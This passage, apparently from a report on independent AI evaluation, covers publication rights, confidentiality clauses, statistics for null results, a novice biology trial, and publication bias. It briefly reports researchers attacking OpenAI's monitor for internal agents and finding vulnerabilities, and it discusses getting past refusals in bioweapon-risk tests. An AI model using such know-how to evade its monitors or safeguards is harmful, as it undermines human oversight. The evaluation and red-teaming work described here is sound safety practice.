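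Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. His reasons were that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster.

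The second reason is serious, and Anthropic clearly didn't use its rights to bury an alarming conclusion. But both reasons support removing the same passages, so an outsider can't tell whether a given cut protected the public or the company. A reader should trust that METR believes its conclusion and give that belief about as much weight as METR's record deserves, but the published evidence supports the conclusion less than it normally would.

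#### FAR.AI's right to publish

According to *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights from its consulting that don't disclose confidential information, and has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may withhold information to prevent a clear safety harm, such as revealing a vulnerability before the developer has patched it, but not merely to spare a company competitive harm.

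However, FAR.AI also signs confidentiality agreements and may assign the rights to its work to the client, so it often cannot comment on these engagements, including its tests of pre-release models. This is compatible with a right to publish everything except confidential information, because that right covers very little if the client's contract makes the test results confidential.

If FAR.AI has published nothing about an unreleased model, readers can't tell whether it tested the model or what it found. Its silence about a public model is slightly more informative, because FAR.AI refuses any agreement that would jeopardise its freedom to comment on public models. FAR.AI could retest a model after its release and publish the new results, but by then the developer has already decided to launch it, and someone has to pay for the second test.

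#### AVERI and Google's double-blind test

AVERI's test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was double-blind. Google could not see AVERI's prompts, which were unused prompts from a set of safety tests called AILuminate, and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

According to MINT, both sides approved the code that would run on the secure machine, agreed who would receive the results, and then sent in their encrypted material. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the model's answers. Its confidential report to Google included some small-scale figures, but the public got only a technical report on the method, without a safety score.

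The technical report acknowledges that AVERI could not inspect all the code, and that Google's own services helped to verify that the machine was running what both sides had approved. A reader who trusts Google to some extent can conclude that the method works for a small model on a single chip, but not whether the model is safe.

Leaving out the overall score would be harder to justify in a routine evaluation than in a demonstration of a method. AVERI already had the graded answers, and publishing an overall score would have revealed neither the prompts nor the weights. The technology can remove two common reasons for secrecy, but the evaluator still needs a contract that lets it publish the score.

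### Good reasons to withhold something

A report on whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon can usually include the model's score, but it shouldn't include the model's best instructions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in an article summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding hazardous datasets and techniques for breaking safeguards. Under Apollo's rule, projects start out secret, so disclosure has to be justified rather than secrecy. That makes sense for raw material such as a working attack, but a finding about a model's behaviour should start out public, because the people who would rather keep it secret tend to have more say than those who would benefit from it. Evaluators haven't agreed on what to publish and what to withhold, and participants in a discussion reported by the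 UK AI Security Institute called it an open question.

Unpatched flaws are different because the danger ends once they are fixed. In the monitor example, even a vague description of the weakness might tell an attacker where to look, so the developer should have time to fix it before publication. After the fix, secrecy is no longer needed, and the description may help other companies with similar monitors.

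Secret test items need protection from developers as well as from the public, because developers can train models on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is difficult to trust fully if the evaluator's own material is unprotected. SecureBio keeps some tasks to itself and compares models' scores on these with those on tasks that others have seen. It doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests. It reports overall statistics so that nobody can identify individual tasks and optimise for them.

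Private tests can contain wrong answer keys just as public ones can, but outsiders can't find the errors. An evaluator with secret items should let somebody from another organisation check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the error rate.

#### Keeping a reason from becoming a pretext

Each of these grounds is easy to misuse. A company can describe an embarrassing result as hazardous, or take a year to fix a flaw it doesn't want to discuss. An evaluator can call its test items secret to keep anyone from checking them.

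A time limit on withholding results works best for flaws the developer can fix. If the evaluator can publish after 90 days whether or not the developer has fixed the flaw, the developer has a reason to hurry. Occasionally a fix will take longer, so a neutral party should be able to grant one extension. A time limit works poorly for instructions for making a weapon, which may be just as dangerous in ten years.

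A public notice that a study took place would prevent the trick of running four tests and publishing only one report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* comes close to this by listing METR's evaluations with their dates and marking each as a partnership or as having had no company involvement. But it lists only public reports, so it would omit a study that ended without one. Notices should appear automatically, because if evaluators can choose which studies to announce, readers can't infer anything from a missing announcement. They should also wait until the model is public or a fixed period has passed, since an immediate notice could reveal a planned launch.

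Similarly, Illinois's SB 315 will soon require developers above its revenue threshold to publish a summary of each annual compliance audit. The law won't require them to disclose other tests they commission privately.

An outside referee can decide whether a passage is really dangerous or confidential. SecureBio already does something like this for biological hazards by consulting academics, civil society and governments. Few people in such a small field qualify, because the referee must understand the subject, sign the same confidentiality agreement and have no ties to either side. Both sides should therefore agree on a referee before testing starts, when neither knows which side the referee's decision is likely to favor. When a passage must stay out of the public version, Brundage and colleagues propose that the full report still go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases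 to regulators.

### Clauses for the access agreement

An evaluator of an unreleased model could propose these terms:

> (Evaluator) may publish its methods, results and conclusions, whatever they are, when (Developer) releases the model or 180 days after testing ends, whichever comes first. (Evaluator) will send (Developer) a draft at least 14 days before publication. (Developer) may point out errors, and (Evaluator) will decide whether to correct them. (Developer) may ask for the removal of specific passages that reveal a trade secret, personal data, usable instructions for causing serious harm or an unfixed security flaw. It will give its reason in writing. Test scores, conclusions and the existence of this study are not confidential after the publication date. If the two sides disagree about a passage, (referee) will decide within 10 days, and (Evaluator) may publish everything else in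 the meantime. (Evaluator) may publish a passage about a security flaw after 90 days, unless (referee) grants one extension of up to 90 days. The report will mark each removal, give the reason and state whether the conclusions depend on the missing material. (Developer) will not disclose (Evaluator)'s private test items or train on them. If either side ends the study early, (Evaluator) may still publish a notice on the publication date that names both parties and the model and gives the testing dates and the reason for stopping. Payment does not depend on the results. Either side may publish these terms, which override any other confidentiality agreement between them.

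The last sentence is easy to overlook. Many evaluators will already have signed a general confidentiality agreement to begin talks, and that agreement's definition of confidential information could override all the terms before that sentence.

A developer may well refuse some of these terms. Even METR, which has one of the strongest reputations in the field, offered companies a silent exit to get its pilot started. An evaluator with less bargaining power should first accept a longer delay, since a late result is much more useful than a permanently secret one. It should concede the public notice and the right to publish the terms last. If it can't get even those, it can still do the work as a private consultant, but it shouldn't call it an independent evaluation.

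### Clauses for the grant

The invented team needs no access agreement, because it is auditing public items with public models. It does need to read the benchmark's licence before it promises to publish every judgement. It also has a small hazard problem of its own. The benchmark tests whether responses are safe, so some of the responses that the team has saved may contain instructions that nobody should reprint. The grant agreement could cover both points:

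> The team alone decides what its report says. It will publish the report and every judgement, whether it finds many faults, few or none. It will send the same draft to the funder and the benchmark's maker on the same day, and both will have 14 days to comment. Neither can require a change or delay publication. The team will publish the maker's reply, up to 1,000 words, unedited alongside the report. The team may leave out a model's response if it contains usable instructions for serious harm and (name) agrees. It will still publish the item's number, its judgement and the reason for leaving the response out. If the licence forbids reprinting items, the team will refer to them by number. If the team has not published within three months after the planned date, the funder may publish the protocol and the judgements, with the same omissions. The funder will not ask for money back because of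 the findings. Both sides may publish this agreement.

The funder can publish after three months because the team may also fail to publish the result. A team that has found six minor faults in 248 items, and has just received an offer of more exciting work, may never write the report.

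## Writing up null, adverse and inconclusive results

Suppose the invented team has read 248 of the benchmark's 700 items and found nothing seriously wrong. The summary "We found no serious faults" would be true, but it would also be true if the team had read ten items in one afternoon. Readers can tell the two audits apart only if the team describes its search as well as its result.

### What readers need to know about the search

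Evaluators should state what they looked for and what would have counted as finding it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In one of its made-up examples, the evaluators decide in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill in laboratory troubleshooting, because the multiple-choice test is much easier than real laboratory work. They treat a score above 60% as only minor evidence that the model has the skill. Failing an easy test therefore supports a null result much better than failing a hard one.

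STREAM also asks what evidence would have changed the evaluators' conclusion, and whether they registered that beforehand. The invented team could state in its protocol that it will advise developers to stop quoting the benchmark if at least 5% of the sampled items are faulty. Readers would then know that the team was prepared to reach the opposite conclusion.

A report on a model's abilities needs to describe the elicitation, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts, compute limits and hours people spent improving these. Even a one-line summary can say how much effort went into the work. METR reports that in October 2026 one of its employees and one from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, but if they had found none, the time they spent would have been the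 most useful fact in the summary.

Access can matter even more than effort. SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its biology tests. A refusal lowers the raw score but doesn't show that the model couldn't answer, and someone who got past the safeguards might get the answer. The report should therefore include the number of refusals and whether the developer supplied a version of the model without safeguards.

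Evaluators should also list what they planned but didn't do, and explain why. Otherwise, a reader who sees that a report on biological risk covers virology may assume it covers toxins too.

### How much a clean sample can rule out

If a share $p$ of a benchmark's items is faulty, the chance that a random sample of $n$ items contains no faults is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest fault rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

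$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

When a sample of 40 items contains no faults, the 95% upper limit on the true fault rate is 7.2%. For 248 items it is 1.2%. If the true rate were above the limit, a sample of that size would contain at least one fault more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives almost the same limits.

For a benchmark of only 700 items, the limits are slightly lower, at 49 faulty items (7.0%) after a clean sample of 40 and six (0.9%) after a clean sample of 248. If seven items were faulty, a sample of 248 would miss them all only 4.6% of the time.

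The same arithmetic applies to a model that fails every attempt at a dangerous task. After ten failures in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. An evaluator needs 299 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 1%. Even a 1% success rate may not be reassuring, because a person who could try 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

These limits also assume that the evaluators recognise what they are looking for when they see it. The team can test this by copying ten items from outside the sample, breaking their scoring rules on purpose and mixing them in with the real ones. Reviewing the ten would cost about $3,000, which the team can take from its reserve. If the reviewers catch a share $s$ of the faults they read, and $D$ of the benchmark's $N$ items are faulty, the chance that they report none is roughly

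$$\left(1-\frac{s\,n}{N}\right)^{D}$$

Suppose the reviewers catch nine of the ten planted faults. With $s$ at 0.9, the limit rises from six faulty items to seven. But ten is a small number, and reviewers who catch only 61% of faults would still find at least nine out of ten about one time in twenty. At 61%, the limit is 12 items, or 1.7%. The team can also plant only the kinds of fault it has thought of, so the test can't show whether the reviewers would notice a new kind.

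### Failing to find a difference

Comparisons between models produce a different sort of null result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. ISED would report a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for how the model might do on similar questions. If another model answers 87 correctly, the two intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to believe that the second model is better.

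The study didn't find a difference between the two models, but it hasn't shown that the difference is small. If their results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 points in favour of the first model to 14 points in favour of the second. Models usually answer the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison can narrow this interval.

Equivalence testing can show that. Before the study, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They claim equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Analysts often use a 90% interval, because that amounts to testing each end at the 5% level. With a margin of 5 points, the two models in the example would fail the test. Since the data don't demonstrate a difference either, the result is inconclusive.

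In safety work, often only one direction matters. A developer who wants to show that a model gives novices little help needs only the upper end of the interval to be below the margin. The margin has to come from a judgement about harm, and the researchers have to fix it in advance. Otherwise they can pick a margin just wide enough to contain the interval.

A larger sample won't help if the test can't show the difference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both its model o3 and the earlier o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later used a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Scores on the easier version may have been near the highest it could usefully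 measure, in which case adding more questions of the same kind would have produced a more precise null result that was still misleading.

### A trial with 153 laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group, with 76 people, could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 people could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without protocols or human guidance.

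The preregistered main outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI either cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

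So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this outcome. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%.

Hong and colleagues noticed the problem and added an unplanned analysis that combined the evidence from all five tasks in the study. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two upper limits match by coincidence.) They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

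People could summarise this trial very differently. An overclaiming summary might be:

> AI does not help beginners do the laboratory work needed to make a virus. In a randomised trial, people with AI did slightly worse than people without it.

This treats a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none, and it treats the gap between four people and five as meaningful. Writing that "AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed" would overclaim in the other direction, because the interval is also consistent with AI having no effect or even making novices somewhat less likely to succeed.

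A dismissive summary might be:

> Only nine people finished the main tasks, so the trial tells us nothing about whether AI helps.

But the trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase, which some people might have expected from the models' scores on biology benchmarks. Besides the final outcome, the researchers tracked 22 steps, and the AI group did better at 21 of them. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The chat records help to explain the weak result in assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials.

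An accurate summary takes more words:

In an eight-week trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those who could use AI models from mid-2025 completed three core tasks in producing a virus, compared with 6.6% of those who could use only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of completing all three, or greatly reduced it. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also got further in most procedures. The trial did not include newer models or experienced users.

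The paper's abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" completion but were associated with a modest benefit. The first claim is a little too strong. If the margin had been a doubling, the trial would have failed a one-sided equivalence test, since even a 90% interval would end at roughly 2.2. The second claim relies mainly on analyses that couldn't exclude chance. But the abstract also gives the numbers, so a careful reader can correct for both problems.

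The cell-growing task shows why the main analysis has to be chosen before the results are known. Among all participants, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025). A writer who wanted a positive headline could have chosen the second comparison. Hong and colleagues reported both and used the full group as their default.

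### What the reporting formats ask for

STREAM has 28 criteria, grouped under the threat, the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with people and the interpretation. It comes with a template for the answers. It applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be easy to extend to other subjects.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation: who the auditors were, how they were chosen, who paid, what access and time they had, and who reviewed the work. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more automated system that gathers published results and benchmark descriptions into one record and flags what is missing, so that evaluators don't have to fill in another form.

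The Canadian guidance is a short list of minimum disclosures for any kind of evaluation. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is mostly about running automated tests and does not cover interpreting results. But its advice on keeping records is useful to anyone interpreting a null result.

| | Detection limits | Funding | Failed attempts |
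|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Asks for scores that would rule an ability in or out, and for uncertainty | No item in its checklist | Asks for results under other test conditions, or a statement that there were none |
| Audit cards | Covered only by a general request for limitations | Asks for funding sources and incentives | No separate item among its main features |
| Evaluation cards | No separate heading | Flags whether the developer or an outsider reported the result | Leaves pilot runs to other records, such as preregistrations |
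| Canadian guidance | Asks for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations | Asks for conflicts of interest and ties to the developer | No separate item |
| International network | Asks for uncertainty and, where possible, a power analysis | No item | Asks for records of settings tried and discarded |

A power analysis calculates how large a study has to be to detect an effect of a given size, so the network comes closest to asking for a detection limit. But it asks evaluators to use the calculation to choose the number of items, not to tell readers afterwards what the study could have missed. None of the five formats clearly covers all three things. An evaluator with a null result could start from STREAM, then add the questions about money and access from audit cards and the record of discarded settings from the network.

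Such a record matters because a null result from one prompt and a null result from the best of 50 prompts support different conclusions. It also matters for striking results, because an evaluator who tries enough settings will eventually get a high score by luck. The network therefore tells evaluators to adjust their settings on one part of a benchmark and report the score on another.

That precaution makes small differences harder to detect, because fewer items count toward the reported score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustment and the other 20–30% for the reported score. On a benchmark of 100 items, the final score would come from 20 to 30 questions, with a margin of error of around 20 points. A report should give the number of items behind the final score as well as the size of the whole benchmark.

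### How far existing reports comply

Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in their summary, and no report met the other seven. The missing items included full details of elicitation and the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion, both of which a reader needs to judge a null result.

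The companies often left out different information. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while the other two companies gave expert scores but no intervals. Google's original report showed only that Gemini beat earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six results, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the rest.

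All three reports came out before STREAM, so they show what companies chose to report, not whether companies would follow a standard. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might have scored the reports differently. They suspect that reporting has become more detailed over time.

Reports contain even less information about the evaluators. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.30 for limitations, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how an evaluator was selected and paid. Only three reports gave any details about selection or payment, and those were mostly about people who took the tests for comparison, not the auditors. None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would go out of date.

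Reuel and colleagues looked at far more results in much less depth. Their system covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, and 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. These figures depend on what the system could extract, so some of the missing settings may be in documents that it didn't read. The system also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, and this finding is probably more robust. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. A null result deserves some caution if nobody else has tried to reproduce it.

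### Writing up a fault

An adverse result needs more checking before publication, because a false accusation can harm a benchmark or company long after a correction appears. Someone other than the person who found the fault should reproduce it. In the invented audit, that means applying the scoring rule to a saved model response and confirming that the verdict is wrong. If no saved response triggers the fault, the reviewers should write one that does.

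#### Grading severity

A count that mixes spelling mistakes with broken scoring rules isn't very useful. The invented team could call a fault critical if the rule gives the wrong verdict on a response that a model produced, and serious if it does so only on a plausible response that the reviewers wrote. A fault would be minor if the wording is unclear but every verdict is right. Only critical and serious faults would count toward the fault rate. The team should define these grades in its protocol, because it might otherwise be tempted to upgrade minor faults when it finds few others.

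The report should also separate rules that fail safe responses from rules that pass unsafe ones, because the two kinds of error might cancel out in a model's average score. Rescoring the models without the faulty items shows how much the faults change the scores.

A comparison also helps readers judge how severe a finding is. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models refused over 90%. This unfavourable result would be hard to interpret without the figure for other models. The model also responded correctly to 99% of safe requests, which shows that its developer had not simply made it refuse everything.

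#### The right of reply

Reed and colleagues sent each company's safety team a summary of the judgements on its report, with the reasons, and asked for objections. They considered the objections before settling their assessments and published the details. The reasons matter because a company can't usefully dispute a score without them.

For every alleged fault, the invented team should send the benchmark's maker the item, response, verdict and explanation. It should then publish each objection with the decision it led to. If the reviewers disagree about an objection, someone who didn't make the original judgement should decide.

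A right of reply can bias the result even when everyone behaves well. The maker will challenge items that the team wrongly called faulty but has no reason to point out faults that the team missed, so corrections will mostly lower the count of faulty items. To balance this, the team can reread one item it judged sound for every item it rereads at the maker's request. If the audit found no faults, the maker has nothing to dispute, and developers whose models scored badly are the most likely to find a mistake. They can do so only if the team also publishes its judgements on the items it judged sound.

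#### Corrections

Only five of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined gave the public a way to send comments or corrections. A contact address and a dated list of changes cost almost nothing to add. When evaluators correct a figure, they should keep the old one visible beside the new one, because other people may already have quoted it.

Null results need corrections as well. If a reader found a serious fault in one of the 248 items the team had called sound, the plausible maximum for the whole benchmark would rise from six faulty items to 11, even before allowing for other faults the reviewers missed. The team should then change its summary and tell any developer that had quoted the audit in a system card.

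### When the study cannot tell

A report of an inconclusive result should explain why it is inconclusive and what would settle the question. Suppose the funder had stopped the audit after the pilot, which found four faulty items out of 40. The estimate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. "We found that 10% of items are faulty" would sound too certain, and "we could not reach a conclusion" would leave out the four faults and the fact that the benchmark is probably not flawless. The team could instead write that it found four faults, that the benchmark might be fairly good or badly flawed, and that checking another 208 items would narrow the range to a few percentage points either way.

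If limited access made a result inconclusive, adding more test items may not help. When a model refuses most questions, the evaluator should report how many the model answered, what those answers showed, and that only a version without safeguards could show how it would answer the rest. If a contract keeps these details out of the report, the evaluator should at least state that a lack of access prevented a conclusion.

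### A one-page report on the 700 items

Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers read evaluation reports at a high level, partly for lack of time. The most important limits therefore belong on the first page, next to the result. For the invented audit, assuming that the team added the planted faults, the severity grades and the 5% rule to its protocol, that page could read:

| | |
|---|---|
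| **Title** | No serious faults found in 248 of the 700 items in (benchmark), version (number) |
| **Question** | What share of the items would fail a safe response or pass an unsafe one? |
| **Result** | Null. We found no critical or serious faults in a random sample of 248 items. Six items had unclear wording that did not change any verdict. |
| **What we could have missed** | Up to 7 of the 700 items (1.0%) could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. This allows for reviewers who miss one fault in ten. On the most pessimistic reading of our test of the reviewers, the limit is 12 items (1.7%). |
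| **Doubtful items** | The two reviewers disagreed about nine items, and a third reviewer judged all nine sound. If all nine were faulty, the rate in the sample would be 3.6%. |
| **English and Spanish** | We found no faults in either language. This does not show that they are equally good, since about 2% of the items in either could still be faulty. |
| **Effort** | Two people judged each item, at about 1.5 hours per review. They caught nine of ten planted faults and gave the same verdicts when eight items reappeared. They also spent ten hours looking for unexpected kinds of fault. |
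| **Access** | We used the public items and saved responses from (model A), (model B) and (open-weight model C), with their normal safeguards on. |
| **What would have changed our conclusion** | If at least 13 of the 248 items (5%) had been faulty, we would have advised developers to stop quoting the benchmark. We set this figure in our protocol on (date). |
| **Not done** | We did not check whether models had memorised the items or whether the scores predict behaviour in real use. Nobody read the other 452 items. An automated screen flagged 26 of them, but it also flagged 14 in our sample that the reviewers found to be sound. |
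| **Discarded work** | None. We did not revise our definition of a fault. The logs include every model run. |
| **Funding** | The (name) Foundation paid $120,000, whatever the result. It did not fund the benchmark and could not change this report. We took no money from AI developers or the benchmark's maker. |
| **Reply and corrections** | (Maker) saw the draft on (date) and disputes two of the six comments on wording. Its reply, all our judgements and a list of corrections are at (address). Please send mistakes to (contact). |

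## Publishing null results and what funders should do about them

The one-page report on the 700 items helps nobody if the team never posts it. Researchers in other fields often leave null results unpublished, usually without ever submitting them to a journal.

### Where null results disappear

In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) could count the studies that went unpublished because they had a complete list of those run through TESS (Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences), a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of adults. TESS reviews every proposal, has accepted only 22.9% of them since 2010, and requires samples large enough to detect an effect, so its null results rarely come from careless or tiny studies.

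Franco and colleagues looked for papers from 249 experiments, emailed the researchers when they found none, and analysed 221 of the experiments. Researchers had published roughly 60% of the experiments that supported their hypotheses but only 20% of those with null results, and had never written up 65% of the null results. Among studies that had been written up, the result made no significant difference to the chances of publication.

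Editors may still have influenced researchers indirectly. Of 26 researchers who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 believed that no journal would want it. Nine had given the work lower priority and turned to other projects. Two researchers whose experiments "didn't work out" later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, based on smaller and less representative samples.

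The pattern held after Franco and colleagues controlled for the researchers' publication records, their disciplines and the date of the study, any of which might also have made studies with null results harder to publish.

Some journals try to prevent this bias with registered reports. They review the question and methods first, and promise to publish the paper whatever the researchers find. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary papers but only 44% of registered reports.

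Scheel and colleagues think that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the gap. But researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, so the comparison can't show how much difference the early review made. Even so, it would be surprising if 96% of psychologists' hypotheses were correct.

A published paper can also obscure a null result if the researchers present some other outcome as the main one. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published later.

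None of the earlier trials had declared its main outcome in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, while all of the later ones had. Twelve of the later trials, almost half, found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure and might have looked successful if their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot show registration caused the change. All the trials after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so they cannot separate its effect from that of other changes around then. For example, ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to improve outcomes. A switch from placebos to tougher comparisons is a less likely explanation, because about the same share of trials used placebos in both periods.

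### What is missing from AI evaluation

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI evaluations. It would be hard to do, because the field has no archive like TESS to list every evaluation that was started. *Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, but the evidence it cites for the causes comes from other sciences.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that the lack of published null results now also matters because AI systems that help with research learn biases from the published literature. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes checking whether language models make worse predictions about medical trials in subfields with more publication bias. The concern is reasonable but untested.

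Suppose auditors examine 100 benchmarks, 30 of which have serious flaws, and every audit reaches the right answer. If the auditors published their results at the TESS rates, readers would see 18 of the 30 adverse results and 14 of the 70 null results. They would conclude that 56% of benchmarks are seriously flawed, nearly twice the true share.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, the unpublished results may be the adverse ones, because a developer may have the right to block their publication. A funder that wants to correct both this bias and the bias against null results should therefore require publication of every result, not just null ones.

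### The case against publishing

The most serious objection to publishing null results is that they can give false reassurance. A developer could write "an independent audit found no serious faults" in a system card and leave out the rest of the report. Buyers and regulators might then stop asking questions. If the audit was poor, they could end up worse informed than if they had never heard of it.

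No wording can fully prevent that, and neither can keeping the result private. A benchmark maker that knows of an unpublished null result can still mention it, and then nobody can check how hard the auditors looked. The one-page report has the sample size in its title and the detection limit near the top, so anyone who omits them has to do so deliberately. If the audit was too weak to rule out anything important, the team should call it inconclusive.

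Publishing null results might also fill the field with weak studies, because a reviewer who reads quickly and carelessly can easily find nothing. If a funder paid the same for every null result, it would attract teams that work this way, and their reports would compete with better work for readers' attention.

This is a good argument for checking quality, but a funder can do that without favouring one result. The UK's Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme, which pays for research on treatments used by the National Health Service, publishes a journal for the studies it funds. *Publication rate for funded studies from a major UK health research funder* (Turner, Wright and colleagues, 2013) reports that the journal accepts almost all reports regardless of their results, but turned down nine because they were not good enough. A funder of audits should still post the data and a short explanation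 when it rejects a report, because "poor quality" could otherwise become an excuse for burying an unwelcome result.

The objection about leaked test items is right for private benchmarks, since publishing the items would ruin them. With public items the harm is smaller, but an auditor's written reasons still explain exactly what each scoring rule rewards, and a model trained on them might get a higher score without becoming safer. A null result needs less of this material than an adverse one, because there is no fault to demonstrate. The team could post its verdicts by item number and give the longer reasons to researchers who ask for them, although that would make its work harder to check.

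Writing up a null result also costs money. The invented audit sets aside $12,000 for analysis, writing and publication, which could instead pay for two reviews of each of 40 more items. But if nobody outside the team learns the result, the other $108,000 will have achieved little, and another funder may pay for the same audit again. The one-page report, the protocol and the file of verdicts would be enough for most readers, so a null result doesn't need a long paper.

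Unwelcome results can be very valuable. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis that put the return on the Women's Health Initiative at about $140 for every dollar spent, even though its trials of hormone treatment found harm or no benefit for the heart. That study was unusually important, so a benchmark audit is unlikely to match its return, but the example shows why a funder shouldn't judge a study's value by whether the treatment worked.

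The last objection is that a null result could help someone misuse a model. An attacker who reads about ten failed attacks on a model's safeguards knows which ten methods to skip. Someone who reads that a model gives poor advice on growing a virus may switch to a better model. Evaluators should accept this objection for tests of dangerous capabilities and keep such details out of the public version. They can still publish that they ran the test, how much effort they put in and what they concluded overall. The objection hardly applies to an audit that found a public benchmark's scoring rules to be sound.

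### When a short notice is enough

Some studies don't warrant a full report. An audit may stop early because the reviewers leave, or the details may be too dangerous to publish. Of the 628 HTA projects that Turner and colleagues examined, 13 ended early, for reasons such as too few patients or a third party's refusal to release data. A short note explaining why a project stopped would be enough to help the next team that tries something similar.

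A notice for a stopped audit could read:

> We began an audit of (benchmark), version (number), on (date), with $21,000 from the (name) Foundation. We planned to check 248 of its 700 items, but stopped after 40 because both main reviewers took other jobs. Two of the 40 were faulty. The true share of faulty items could be from about 1% to 17%, so we cannot say whether the benchmark is sound. We will not write a full report. Our protocol, verdicts and record of hours are at (address).

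The team could write this in an hour. A completed audit of a benchmark that developers cite would need more detail, because readers would need to know how well the reviewers detected faults. An adverse result would also need more, because the benchmark's maker cannot respond to or fix faults that the team hasn't described.

### What a funder can require

#### A public register

A funder can list each audit on a web page when it signs the grant, with the question, the team, the amount and the report's due date. Outsiders can then see which reports are missing, as Franco and colleagues could with the TESS experiments. The page would also put some pressure on the funder, which might otherwise lose interest in a dull result.

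American clinical trials show that registers and deadlines aren't enough on their own. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials (the organisations responsible for them, which may not be the ones paying) to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. Rules that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers.

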